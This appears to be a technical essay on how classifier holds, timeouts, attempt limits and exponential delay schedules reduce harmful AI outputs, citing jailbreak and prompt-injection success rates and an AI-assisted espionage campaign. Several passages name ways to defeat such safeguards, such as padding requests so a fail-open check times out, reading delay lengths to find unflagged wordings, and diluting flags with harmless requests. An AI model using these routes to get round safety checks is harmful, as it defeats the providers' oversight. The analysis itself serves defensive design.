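Suppose a provider holds 100 harmful responses and its check has a recall of 90%. The check catches 90 responses, and the provider releases the other 10. If the provider holds every response for an hour but runs the same check, it still releases 10, each of them an hour late. In general,

harmful responses released = harmful responses held × (1 − recall)

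The length of the hold does not appear in the formula. The provider has to wait until the check finishes, and any time beyond that is an idle delay.

A longer hold helps if the provider uses the time for a better check. If a one-second check catches 80% of harmful responses and a five-second check catches 95%, holding responses for four more seconds reduces the number released from 20 to 5 out of every 100 harmful responses.

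Some checks, such as DoubtProbe, use the extra time to analyze the request further. A language model turns the request into a structured summary, and another step rebuilds the request from the summary alone. The system then compares the rebuilt request with the original. Missing parts are a warning sign, because attackers often scatter the parts of a harmful request among lists, code or symbols, and some of those parts tend to get lost in the rebuilding. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original request. Yin and colleagues report that in tests with the open model Qwen2.5-72B, DoubtProbe reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 29.3% to 10.0%, and that of attacks disguised as code from 15.2% to 0.1%. It flagged about 2% of harmless requests.

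Adding a second check helps less if it misses the same harmful responses as the first. Two checks that each catch 90% of harmful responses would together miss 1 in 100 if their mistakes were unrelated. If both miss the same responses, they still miss 10 in 100.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that this overlap can be large:

| Subject | Recall on requests | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
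|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure probably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the request or the response. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, overall recall would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, adding request checks raised recall by less than one percentage point over checking responses alone.

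At these rates, the checks would miss about 5 of 100 harmful biology conversations and 19 of 100 harmful cybersecurity conversations. The rates may differ in everyday use because OpenAI chose difficult test cases. Some were borderline conversations from real traffic, and others were synthetic examples of harmful behaviour that it had not yet seen from users.

Recall can also fall sharply when somebody finds a method that the check doesn't recognise. In every round of its tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found methods that worked across many forbidden cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers would lack, including access to the checking model's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Holding these responses for longer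 would not have helped, since the check would still have passed them.

The formula also leaves out harmful responses that the provider never holds. If a fast classifier selects 80 of 100 harmful responses for a hold, and a slower check catches 90% of those, the provider stops 72. Of the 28 that reach users, 8 passed the slower check and 20 were never held, so even a perfect slower check would not stop those 20.

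### When a check doesn't finish

Sometimes a check returns no result because the server that runs it is overloaded or the connection fails. The provider needs a limit on how long it will wait, called a timeout, and a rule for what to do when the limit passes. Engineers call a system that releases the response "fail-open" and one that blocks it "fail-closed".

Suppose a provider holds 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses during a busy hour, and one check in ten fails to finish. The checks that do finish catch 90% of harmful responses and, to keep the example simple, never block a harmless one. Of the 100 harmful responses, 10 time out, the check catches 81 and it misses 9:

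| Rule after a timeout | Harmful responses released | Harmless responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 19 | 0 |
| Block | 9 | 100 |

If the checking service breaks down completely, the release rule lets all 100 harmful responses through, while the block rule leaves everyone whose response is on hold without an answer.

The release rule also gives attackers a reason to slow the check down. Cloudflare's filter splits long text into smaller pieces and checks each one, which can take more time. If the timeout is fixed, an attacker could add pages of filler to a harmful request in the hope that the check would run out of time. The provider could prevent this by allowing more time for longer text or by limiting how long the text can be.

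Cloudflare uses both rules, depending on the customer's settings. Customers can set each category of harm to "block" or "flag". When the checking model doesn't respond, Cloudflare blocks the request if at least one category is set to "block". If the customer has only set categories to "flag", the request goes ahead unchecked. Cloudflare explains that this keeps the service available. It also gives up little protection, because a customer who chose "flag" had not asked Cloudflare to stop the content.

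For delayed streaming, OpenAI describes what happens when a check passes or fails, but not what should happen if it never finishes. Its advice is clearer for AI agents, which can run programs and change files as well as write text. If an agent can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI tells developers to review each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and to "fail closed when review is unavailable", which means blocking the action. An agent's action, like text a user has already read, may be impossible to undo.

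OpenAI applies a similar rule to Astra, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. As *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a monitor can pause a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, where there may be no one watching, the task stops.

A provider could use different rules for different kinds of suspected harm. It could release a response after a timeout when the suspected harm is minor, such as mild profanity, and block it when the subject is biological weapons. It could also send the request to a weaker model after a timeout, as Anthropic does with flagged biology questions.

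## How much does limiting attempts reduce harmful outputs?

Limiting attempts helps most when each attempt has a small chance of working and the sender would otherwise make many. It helps little when a request either works the first time or never works.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts don't affect one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

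P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. A hundred attempts produce one harmful output on average, but some senders get several and others get none, so the chance of getting at least one is below 100%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
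|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When k × p is well below 1, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is roughly k × p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Halving the attempts then nearly halves the chance of success. With p at 1%, cutting attempts from 20 to 10 lowers the chance from 18.2% to 9.6%, but cutting them from 1,000 to 500 only lowers it from almost 100% to 99.3%. A limit has to be well below 1/p to reduce the chance much, so a provider that doesn't know p can't tell whether a limit of 100 attempts is strict or useless.

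A better classifier lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, while a limit lowers the number of attempts, and the expected number of successes is the product of the two. A sender with a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting either number to a tenth lowers that to about 9.5%, and cutting both lowers it to about 1%.

### When more attempts change nothing

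Now suppose that 1% of requests always get a harmful answer and the other 99% never do. A test that sends each request once will measure a success rate of 1%, the same as if every request had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. But repeating a failed request will never work, so limiting repeats prevents no harmful outputs.

Real requests can also fall somewhere in between. In all three rows of this table, the average success rate of a single attempt is 1%:

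| How success varies between requests | Requests that worked within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One request in ten works 10% of the time, the others never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate, differences between requests can only lower the share that eventually succeeds, because extra attempts add little for requests that were already likely to succeed and nothing for those that can't. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the true share may be much lower.

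However, the sender can reword the request. If one wording in a hundred always works and the sender tries a new one each time, each attempt again has a 1% chance of success and the original formula applies. The all-or-nothing pattern makes a limit pointless only if rewording also fails, perhaps because the model recognises the subject however the sender describes it.

A sender's chance of success may also change from one attempt to the next. A limit of ten attempts is more effective against someone who learns from each refusal, because their fiftieth attempt is more likely to succeed than their first. It is less effective against someone who starts with their best wording, because most of their chance of success is in the first few attempts, which the limit allows.

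### How the chance varies between requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how much the chance of a harmful answer differs between requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a request's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular behaviour, which can be measured by sending the request many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Many requests had a small but non-zero probability, often below 1%. Even requests that the model nearly always refused sometimes got useful instructions, so requests don't simply divide into those that always succeed and those that never do.

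The assumption that every request has the same chance doesn't fit either. For n requests with different probabilities, the formula becomes

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. A sender who tries more wordings therefore benefits twice. They get more chances, and they are more likely to come across an unusually effective wording.

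Jones and colleagues found that the second benefit grows in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches. For large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−a)

where C and a are constants that they fit to test results. Suppose the best request in 100 works one time in 10,000, and the best in 1,000 works one time in 1,000. In logarithms to base 10, the left side is 4 for the first group and 3 for the second, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by three quarters. The next two values are 2.25 and about 1.7. The best request in 10,000 would then work about 0.6% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

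To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the curve to a small sample and predicted the highest probability in a much larger sample. When they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The models were versions of Claude from 2024, and most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging whole answers. The simulated senders also didn't learn from refusals, though real senders may. Jones and colleagues were mainly interested in the total number of requests a model receives. With billions of requests a day, somebody may come across a rare failure even if no single account sends many requests.

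### Success by number of attempts in developers' tests

Few developers publish data on how attack success rises with the number of attempts. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found such data only in Anthropic's. Those results concern prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email.

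Prompt injection differs from a user asking for harmful content because the user is normally the victim. The attacker may not have an account with the provider, so limiting the user's requests would penalise the wrong person. An attack also counts as successful when the agent carries out an unwanted action, such as sending private data to a stranger. The results are therefore useful for seeing how success grows with attempts, but they don't measure how often a provider's model would answer a dangerous question.

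The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows what the formula predicts if every attempt has the same 4.7% chance:

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

Over the first ten attempts, success rose almost as it would if the attempts were independent. The next ninety added much less than the formula predicts, probably because some targets were fairly easy and others very hard. A limit of one attempt instead of ten would have reduced success by 86%, and a limit of ten instead of a hundred would have reduced it by 47%.

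Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its newer models did so well that the results no longer told them apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a new one, with 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. It gives these success rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
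| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The rates for one attempt are so small that rounding them affects the formula's result, which for Opus 5 could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%. In all three cases, though, allowing one attempt instead of 15 would have reduced the success rate by roughly 85% to 90%.

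In another set of tests, the attackers refined their attacks by interacting with models. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. These are the results for Opus 5 with reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards, next to the number of scenarios the formula predicts:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Formula |
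|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 40 of 129 |

The computer tests come close to the all-or-nothing pattern. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario worked, so a limit of ten would have cut the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from near certainty to about 54%. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, so a limit would have made no difference.

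The success rate of repeated attempts can vary widely between settings, even for the same model. According to VentureBeat, 200 prompt-injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a programming environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards lowered the latter to 57.1%. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt-injection tests.

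A long run of failed attacks does not prove that a model is safe. Willison (2026) points out that although 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant failed in a test, someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would put the chance of success per attempt below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but that estimate would not apply to kinds of attack that nobody tried.

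A provider could find out which pattern fits its service by sending a sample of previously flagged requests to its model many times, both unchanged and reworded. If the harmful outputs are spread over many requests, a limit will prevent a good share of them. If they come from a few requests that nearly always work, the provider would do better to fix the model's responses to those.

### When a delay limits the number of attempts

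A sender can make up for a delay by opening more connections. Consider a program that keeps c requests open at once and sends a new one whenever an answer arrives. If the service needs s seconds to answer and the operator adds a delay of d seconds, each connection completes one request every s + d seconds. The total is

requests per second = c / (s + d)

With an answer time of 5 seconds and a delay of 5 seconds, one connection makes 0.1 requests a second and ten connections make one a second:

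| Parallel connections | Requests per hour without delay | Requests per hour with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 360 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 3,600 |

The delay halves the rate in both cases. But the sender with ten connections still makes five times as many requests as a sender with one connection and no delay. The operator would need a 95-second delay to hold ten connections to 360 requests an hour. Allowing flagged accounts only one open request at a time would achieve the same limit with the original five-second delay.

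A short idle delay affects a simple program more than a determined person, because people who type their requests by hand also spend time reading and thinking. If that takes a minute per attempt, a five-second delay lengthens the cycle from 65 to 70 seconds and reduces the number of attempts by only 7%.

The delay also applies only to attempts that the classifier flags. If it flags 80% of attempts, the average delay is 4 seconds instead of 5, and the sender with one connection makes 400 requests an hour. A sender who finds a wording that the classifier misses avoids the delay, though finding one may take many flagged attempts.

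Combining this formula with the earlier one gives the chance of success within t seconds:

P(success within t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(ct / (s + d))

With a 1% chance of success per attempt and one connection, the five-second delay reduces the chance of success within ten minutes from 70% to 45%, but within an hour only from 99.9% to 97.3%. Reducing the hourly chance to 9.6% would require a delay of nearly six minutes per attempt, which allows ten attempts an hour. A rate limit of ten flagged requests an hour would have the same effect regardless of how many connections the sender opened.

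### Harms that need one answer and harms that need thousands

Some harms need only one successful answer. Once someone has working instructions for making a poison, a second copy adds little. Other harms require many answers, and the damage grows with the number. For example, someone who wants to send personalised fraudulent emails to ten thousand people needs the model to write ten thousand emails.

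For a harm of the first kind, the important figure is the chance of at least one success. For a harm of the second kind, it is the expected number of harmful outputs, which is simply k × p. A limit can hardly affect one while greatly reducing the other. Here is an example in which each request has a 10% chance of success:

| Requests | Chance of at least one harmful output | Expected harmful outputs |
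|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 100 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 1 |

Lowering the limit from 1,000 requests to 100 gives almost no protection against someone who needs one answer, but it stops 90% of the fraudulent emails.

The best-documented harm that took many requests is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

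At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second, which is faster than any person could work. In one example, a database extraction, the model worked for 2 to 6 hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

A strict rate limit would have slowed this campaign considerably. If part of it took 3,600 requests at three a second, that part would have lasted 20 minutes. At 20 requests a minute, it would have taken three hours. Three requests a second is only 180 a minute, and Anthropic's ordinary limits today are far too high to slow that rate.

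A limit on flagged requests would have been less certain to work. The attackers had divided the campaign into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so a classifier that judged each request separately might have flagged few of them. The attackers also used more than one account. A low limit on all requests would have covered the unflagged ones, but it would also have slowed ordinary programmers whose tools send requests just as quickly.

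Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentions another harm of this kind, illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Training takes many examples, so one answer is worth almost nothing to the person collecting them. Limiting an account's requests reduces how many examples it can collect, provided the operator recognises what the account is doing.

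Many dangerous projects lie between these extremes. A sender might need correct answers to 20 questions. If each answer takes 100 attempts on average, the sender would need 2,000 attempts, or 100 days at 20 a day. But a method that works for one question may work for the others, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests of GPT-5.6. The sender would then need perhaps 100 attempts to find the method and only a few more to use it.

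### Time for the provider to respond

Slowing also gives the provider more time to respond before the sender succeeds. If a sender can make r attempts a day and the provider responds after T days, the chance that the sender succeeds first is

P(success before the response) = 1 − (1 − p)^(rT)

In the earlier example, one attempt in 200 works and a limit cuts the sender from 100 attempts an hour to 20 a day:

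| Provider responds after | 100 attempts an hour | 20 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 10 days | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| Never | Eventually 100% | Eventually 100% |

Limiting attempts reduces harmful outputs a lot if the provider responds to flags within two days, and much less if it takes ten. If nobody reviews the flags, the limit only delays the sender.

Slowing requests helps less when the response to flags depends on their number rather than on time. If a program closes any account after its tenth flag, the sender gets ten flagged attempts whether they make them in a minute or a month. Similarly, if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a separate 2% chance of getting the account closed at once, the sender succeeds before the account closes about 20% of the time, at any speed. Slowing helps with the parts of a response that take hours or days, such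 as reading conversations and retraining a classifier.

Slowing requests could make some senders harder to notice. Several requests a second are a sign that a program is sending them, and an account limited to one request every ten minutes no longer shows that sign. The provider can avoid this problem by counting all attempted requests, including those the provider refused.

The espionage campaign is the clearest evidence that a provider can make use of extra time. According to Anthropic, the attackers avoided detection long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. More generally, Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 system card that repeated attempts increase an attacker's chance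 of being detected.

This is indirect evidence for slowing. Anthropic's account of the campaign mentions no throttling. It also doesn't give the campaign's start date or the number of intrusions on each day of the investigation, so it is impossible to calculate how many intrusions a limit would have prevented. In a better test, the provider would randomly slow some flagged accounts and not others, then compare how many harmful outputs each group obtained before the provider acted.

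Jones and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep measuring the elicitation probabilities of the requests it receives and use them to predict how much longer the service can run at low risk. Suppose the best request so far produces a harmful output one time in 10,000, and the provider predicts that the best will reach one in 100 after another million requests. Limiting flagged requests would postpone that point while the provider works on a fix.

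How much a late response helps also depends on the type of harm. Closing an account can't take back an answer the sender already has, so it comes too late if they needed only one. If they need thousands, closing the account halfway through still prevents the other half.

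## How is an exponential delay schedule set?

An exponential schedule has three basic settings: the first delay, the factor by which each new flag multiplies it, and the cap. If d₀ is the first delay, b the factor and C the cap, the delay after an account's k-th flag is

delay(k) = the smaller of C and d₀ × b^(k−1)

With a first delay of one second, a factor of 2 and a cap of one hour, the delays are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on up to 2,048 seconds after the twelfth flag. The thirteenth delay would be 4,096 seconds, which exceeds the cap, so it and every later delay last one hour.

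These delays add up only if the account may have just one request open at a time.

### The total wait

Without a cap, the total wait W over n flags is

W = d₀ + d₀b + d₀b² + … + d₀b^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by b gives almost the same sum, except that it starts with d₀b and ends with d₀b^n. Subtracting the first sum from the second cancels everything in between and leaves (b − 1)W = d₀(b^n − 1), so

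W = d₀ × (b^n − 1) / (b − 1)

The next table shows the totals for a first delay of one second and a factor of 2:

| Flags | Total wait without a cap | Total wait with a one-hour cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 12 days | 9 hours |
| 100 | Far longer than the age of the universe | 3.7 days |

With the cap, the first 12 delays add up to 4,095 seconds and the other 88 last an hour each, for a total of 320,895 seconds. The delay grows exponentially only until it reaches the cap. After that, each flag adds an hour to the total.

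Without the cap, a sender could make 17 flagged attempts on the first day and only eight more in the rest of the year. But the same limits would apply to a harmless user who was repeatedly flagged by mistake. The delay after the 26th flag would last 388 days, which is effectively a ban.

### Working backwards from a tolerated risk

A provider can start from the risk it is willing to accept and calculate the delays from that. In the earlier example, one attempt in 200 works. If staff need two days to review an account's flags, and the provider accepts a 5% chance that the sender succeeds before then, it can allow ten attempts, which give a 4.9% chance. The first ten delays must then add up to at least two days. Turning the formula for the total around gives the first delay for N attempts in a period T:

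d₀ = T × (b − 1) / (b^N − 1)

Many pairs of d₀ and b meet this condition:

| Factor | Delay after 1st flag | After 3rd flag | After 10th flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25 minutes | 57 minutes | 16 hours |
| 2 | 2.8 minutes | 11 minutes | 24 hours |
| 3 | 6 seconds | 53 seconds | 32 hours |

All three schedules limit a persistent sender to ten attempts in two days, but a larger factor means much shorter delays for somebody with only a few flags. The provider needs a second condition to choose a single factor and first delay. It might decide, for example, that a user's first three flags should add no more than about a minute of delay in total. A factor of about 3.1 and a first delay of 4.4 seconds would meet both conditions.

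The calculation assumes that the classifier flags every attempt. If it flags 80% of them, ten attempts produce only eight flags on average, so the first eight delays have to fill the two days. With a factor of 2, the first delay rises from 2.8 minutes to 11.3 minutes. A provider with a weak classifier therefore has to impose longer delays on everyone the classifier flags.

The cap can also make the target impossible to meet. Ten delays that fill two days last 4.8 hours on average, so no choice of d₀ and b will work with a cap below 4.8 hours. The schedule that starts at one second and has a one-hour cap would allow 59 flagged attempts in two days, which gives a 26% chance of success.

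### Limits on password guessing

Websites have long faced a similar problem with people who guess passwords. InCommon is an organisation that helps American universities share login systems, and a message on one of its mailing lists discussed a rule requiring members to limit failed logins (InCommon, 2013). The message said that an exponential delay would satisfy the rule and a strict counter wasn't necessary, because the goal was a low chance of a correct guess over the whole life of the password.

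Some login software lets the server impose such a schedule. Lucia's *Login throttling*, an older guide for a library that programmers use to build login pages, describes a wait that doubles with each failed attempt until the user logs in.

The current US federal standard, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), relies mainly on a fixed limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. After that, the service must disable the password or other login method, and the user has to set it up again. Agencies may choose a lower limit. They may also make the user wait after each failure, with longer waits as the account approaches the limit, for instance from 30 seconds up to an hour.

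NIST suggests the growing wait to protect the account's owner. Somebody could lock another person out by entering 100 wrong passwords, and the waits slow this down. The limit of 100 attempts is the main protection against guessing. An attacker guessing a random six-digit code has about a 0.01% chance of success in 100 attempts. NIST weighed this chance against the trouble of recovering a disabled account.

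A limit of 100 attempts would do little to protect someone whose password is "password". NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore also tells services to reject common passwords, using a list long enough to cover those an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit. An AI provider could do the equivalent by finding the wordings most likely to work and fixing the model's responses to them.

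Other standards allow far more guesses. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an item in an older version of the foundation's web security checklist, lists ever-increasing delays as one of several possible defences. It only requires that nobody can make more than 100 failed attempts an hour on one account, and a constant delay of 36 seconds would meet that limit.

### Why a flag is weaker evidence than a wrong password

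A login server can check whether a password guess is correct, but when a classifier flags a request, the provider knows only that the request resembles harmful ones. The sender's count of flagged requests may therefore include false positives, and it omits any harmful attempts that the classifier misses.

A correct password also gives the service a good reason to reset its count of failed attempts, as NIST recommends, because the person probably owns the account. An AI provider never gets comparable evidence, since a run of unflagged requests could come from a harmless user or from an attacker who has found wording that the classifier doesn't recognise.

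Fingerprint and face recognition come closer to the provider's situation. NIST notes that these comparisons are probabilistic, while other login methods give a definite result. It accepts that the system will sometimes reject the right person, and recommends keeping that below 5% of comparisons. After five failures in a row, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable the method. Systems that can detect fakes, such as a photograph of a face, may allow 10 and 100 failures instead. With the standard limits and 30-second delays, the total wait before the method is disabled is only 22.5 minutes, so the final limit matters much more than the delays.

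Errors in such systems also tend to repeat for the same person. Someone with a worn fingerprint may fail five times in a row, and a toxicologist may trigger flags all day because of her subject. A schedule that treats each flag as new evidence of bad intent would count the same mistake repeatedly.

### What counts as a flag

The provider first has to decide which check can add to the count. At the flagging rates of Anthropic's two-stage system, a user who sends 200 requests a day would get 20 flags a day if the first classifier's decisions counted, and would reach the one-second schedule's one-hour cap on the first day. If only the final decisions counted, the user would get one flag every ten days and reach the cap after about four months.

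Software can also turn one event into many flags. If an AI agent opens a file that triggers the classifier and then sends the file's text with its next 30 requests, counting each request would give the user 31 flags for one file. Automatic retries cause a similar problem. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a chain of five programs with three tries at each step, which can multiply the load on the last program by 243 when something fails. If the provider answered flagged requests with errors, such a chain could go through every step of the delay schedule within seconds.

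Counting each conversation or file only once would avoid most of this. But the provider shouldn't ignore every repeat, because a sender may repeat a request in the hope of a different answer. A reasonable rule might be to ignore repeats that follow an error and count those that follow an answer.

### Weighting flags by score

A classifier's score contains more information than a simple flag. The provider can add up weights based on the scores and use the sum K in place of the number of flags:

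delay = the smaller of C and d₀ × b^(K−1)

with no delay until K reaches 1. If the scores are accurate probabilities, so that 20% of requests with a score of 0.2 really are harmful, K is the expected number of harmful requests the account has sent. Someone with three flags scored 0.2 and one scored 0.9 has a K of 1.5. In the one-second schedule, the delay would be 1.4 seconds, compared with 8 seconds if all four flags counted fully.

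Microsoft uses a broader score to monitor abuse of its Azure OpenAI service. The score is based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional, such as when a customer repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards. Microsoft doesn't describe turning this score into a delay. OpenAI also considers the severity of a violation and the user's track record when it decides what action to take.

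Weighting helps most when false positives have low scores. If the classifier gives the toxicologist's legitimate requests high scores, weighting helps her much less, and the provider would need to correct the classifier or make an exception for her account.

### Decay

Even an accurate classifier will eventually give a busy user a long record of false flags. Someone who sends 200 harmless requests a day, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, gets one flag a day on average. If flags never expire, this user reaches the one-hour cap in about two weeks, and each day's false positive then brings an hour's delay. The provider would be penalizing the user for how long they have had the account.

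The simplest remedy is to reset the count after a quiet period, such as a day without flags. The user then has about a 37% chance of a reset after any given flag, which is the chance that 200 requests in a row avoid a false positive. Reaching the cap takes 12 more flags, each less than a day after the previous one. This would happen to the user about once every 22 months on average.

A quiet period that is too short would help attackers more than harmless users. Suppose the provider resets the count after an hour without flagged requests. A sender could make ten attempts in eight and a half minutes, wait an hour, and start again with a one-second delay. That allows about 210 attempts a day, compared with 24 for a sender who stays at the one-hour cap. If the count resets only after a full day, waiting for the reset is slower than continuing at the cap.

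A gentler method is to subtract flags from the count at a steady pace, much as a token bucket refills. If the provider removes two flags a day, a user who gets one a day will rarely have more than a few. If it removes one every two days, that user's count rises by one every two days on average and still reaches the cap after about 26 days. The provider therefore has to remove flags faster than harmless users collect them. With two flags removed a day, an attacker can make about two flagged attempts a day without lengthening the delays, but if one attempt in 200 succeeds, a success takes 100 days on average.

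Removing two flags a day doesn't much help a harmless account that sends 2,000 requests and collects ten false positives a day. The provider could instead remove one flag for every 100 unflagged requests, which would protect any user with a false positive rate clearly below 1%. But an attacker can send harmless requests too, and at Anthropic's allowance of 4,000 requests a minute, sending 100 takes a second and a half. Limiting how many flags can be removed from an account each day would make this trick less useful.

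The time a provider keeps its records may also set an upper limit on how long a flag takes to decay. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says the company keeps Gemini requests and responses for 55 days to detect violations. Once the text is deleted, a reviewer can no longer check whether an old flag was a mistake, which is a good reason to remove the flag too.

### Exponential backoff in networks

Engineers developed exponential delays in the 1970s to let several computers share one radio channel. If two computers transmitted at once, both messages were lost, and if both tried again after the same pause, the messages collided again. Each computer therefore waited a random time before retrying, chosen from a longer range after each collision.

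Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks, later adopted a version that doubles the range. On an early Ethernet network, the longest possible wait was about a twentieth of a second.

The same method, called exponential backoff, now helps programs cope with overloaded servers. Amazon explains that a client (the program sending the request) waits after a failure, and waits longer after each further one. This gives the server a chance to recover, and the same request may well succeed the next time.

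A client backs off voluntarily because doing so improves its own results, but a person seeking a harmful answer benefits from retrying as soon as possible and can remove any pause from their own software. The provider therefore has to impose the delay on its own servers and keep the count there, linked to the account.

The two kinds of delay also need different recovery rules. When an overloaded server recovers, clients should return to normal speed fairly soon, because they no longer need to wait. Waiting an hour doesn't make a flagged request less harmful, so the provider needs another reason to shorten the delay, such as a long period without flags or a review showing that the flags were mistaken.

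### Random variation

Network engineers add random variation, called jitter, to retry delays so that clients don't all retry at the same moment. An AI provider that delays many requests at once might use jitter for the same reason. Without it, for example, accounts run by the same program could finish their delays together and send a burst of traffic.

Random variation can also hide from the sender which wording the classifier flagged. If the delays are exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the sender can work this out from the length of the wait and use it to search for wording the classifier misses. If the provider varies each delay by up to 50% in either direction, an 8-second delay takes 4 to 12 seconds and a 16-second delay takes 8 to 24, so a 10-second wait could be either. Variation can't disguise very long delays, because a sender would know that an hour's wait isn't normal.

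Varying each delay equally above and below its scheduled length leaves the average wait unchanged. Choosing each delay at random between zero and the scheduled length, as Ethernet does, halves the average wait, so the provider would have to double the first delay and the cap to compensate.

### When to stop delaying and block

A capped schedule never stops a sender completely. Amazon describes the same weakness in client backoff, where clients keep retrying at a constant rate once the waits reach the cap. Amazon usually solves this by limiting the number of retries.

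A provider can base its limit on how likely a sender is to succeed within it. If one attempt in 200 works, a sender has a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 39% chance in 100. The provider might therefore block the account after 20 flags, or pause it until a person has read the requests.

The limit should apply to the count after decay. Otherwise, the harmless user with one false positive a day would lose their account in less than three weeks. Human review also matters more here than at earlier steps, because a block based on mistaken flags does far more damage than a delay of a few seconds.

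### Linear and stepped schedules

Delays can also grow linearly or in steps. In a linear schedule, each flag lengthens the delay by the same amount, a, so the delay after the k-th flag is a × k, and the total over n flags is a × n(n + 1)/2. A stepped schedule keeps the delay constant for several flags and then raises it.

Here are four schedules without a cap or decay, each set to allow ten flagged attempts in two days. The stepped schedule has no delay for the first three flags, one hour for each of the next three, and 11.25 hours for each one after that.

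| Schedule | Delay after 1st flag | After 3rd flag | After 10th flag | Flagged attempts possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours | About 1,825 |
| Stepped | None | None | 11.25 hours | 785 |
| Linear | 52 minutes | 2.6 hours | 8.7 hours | 142 |
| Doubling | 2.8 minutes | 11 minutes | 24 hours | 18 |

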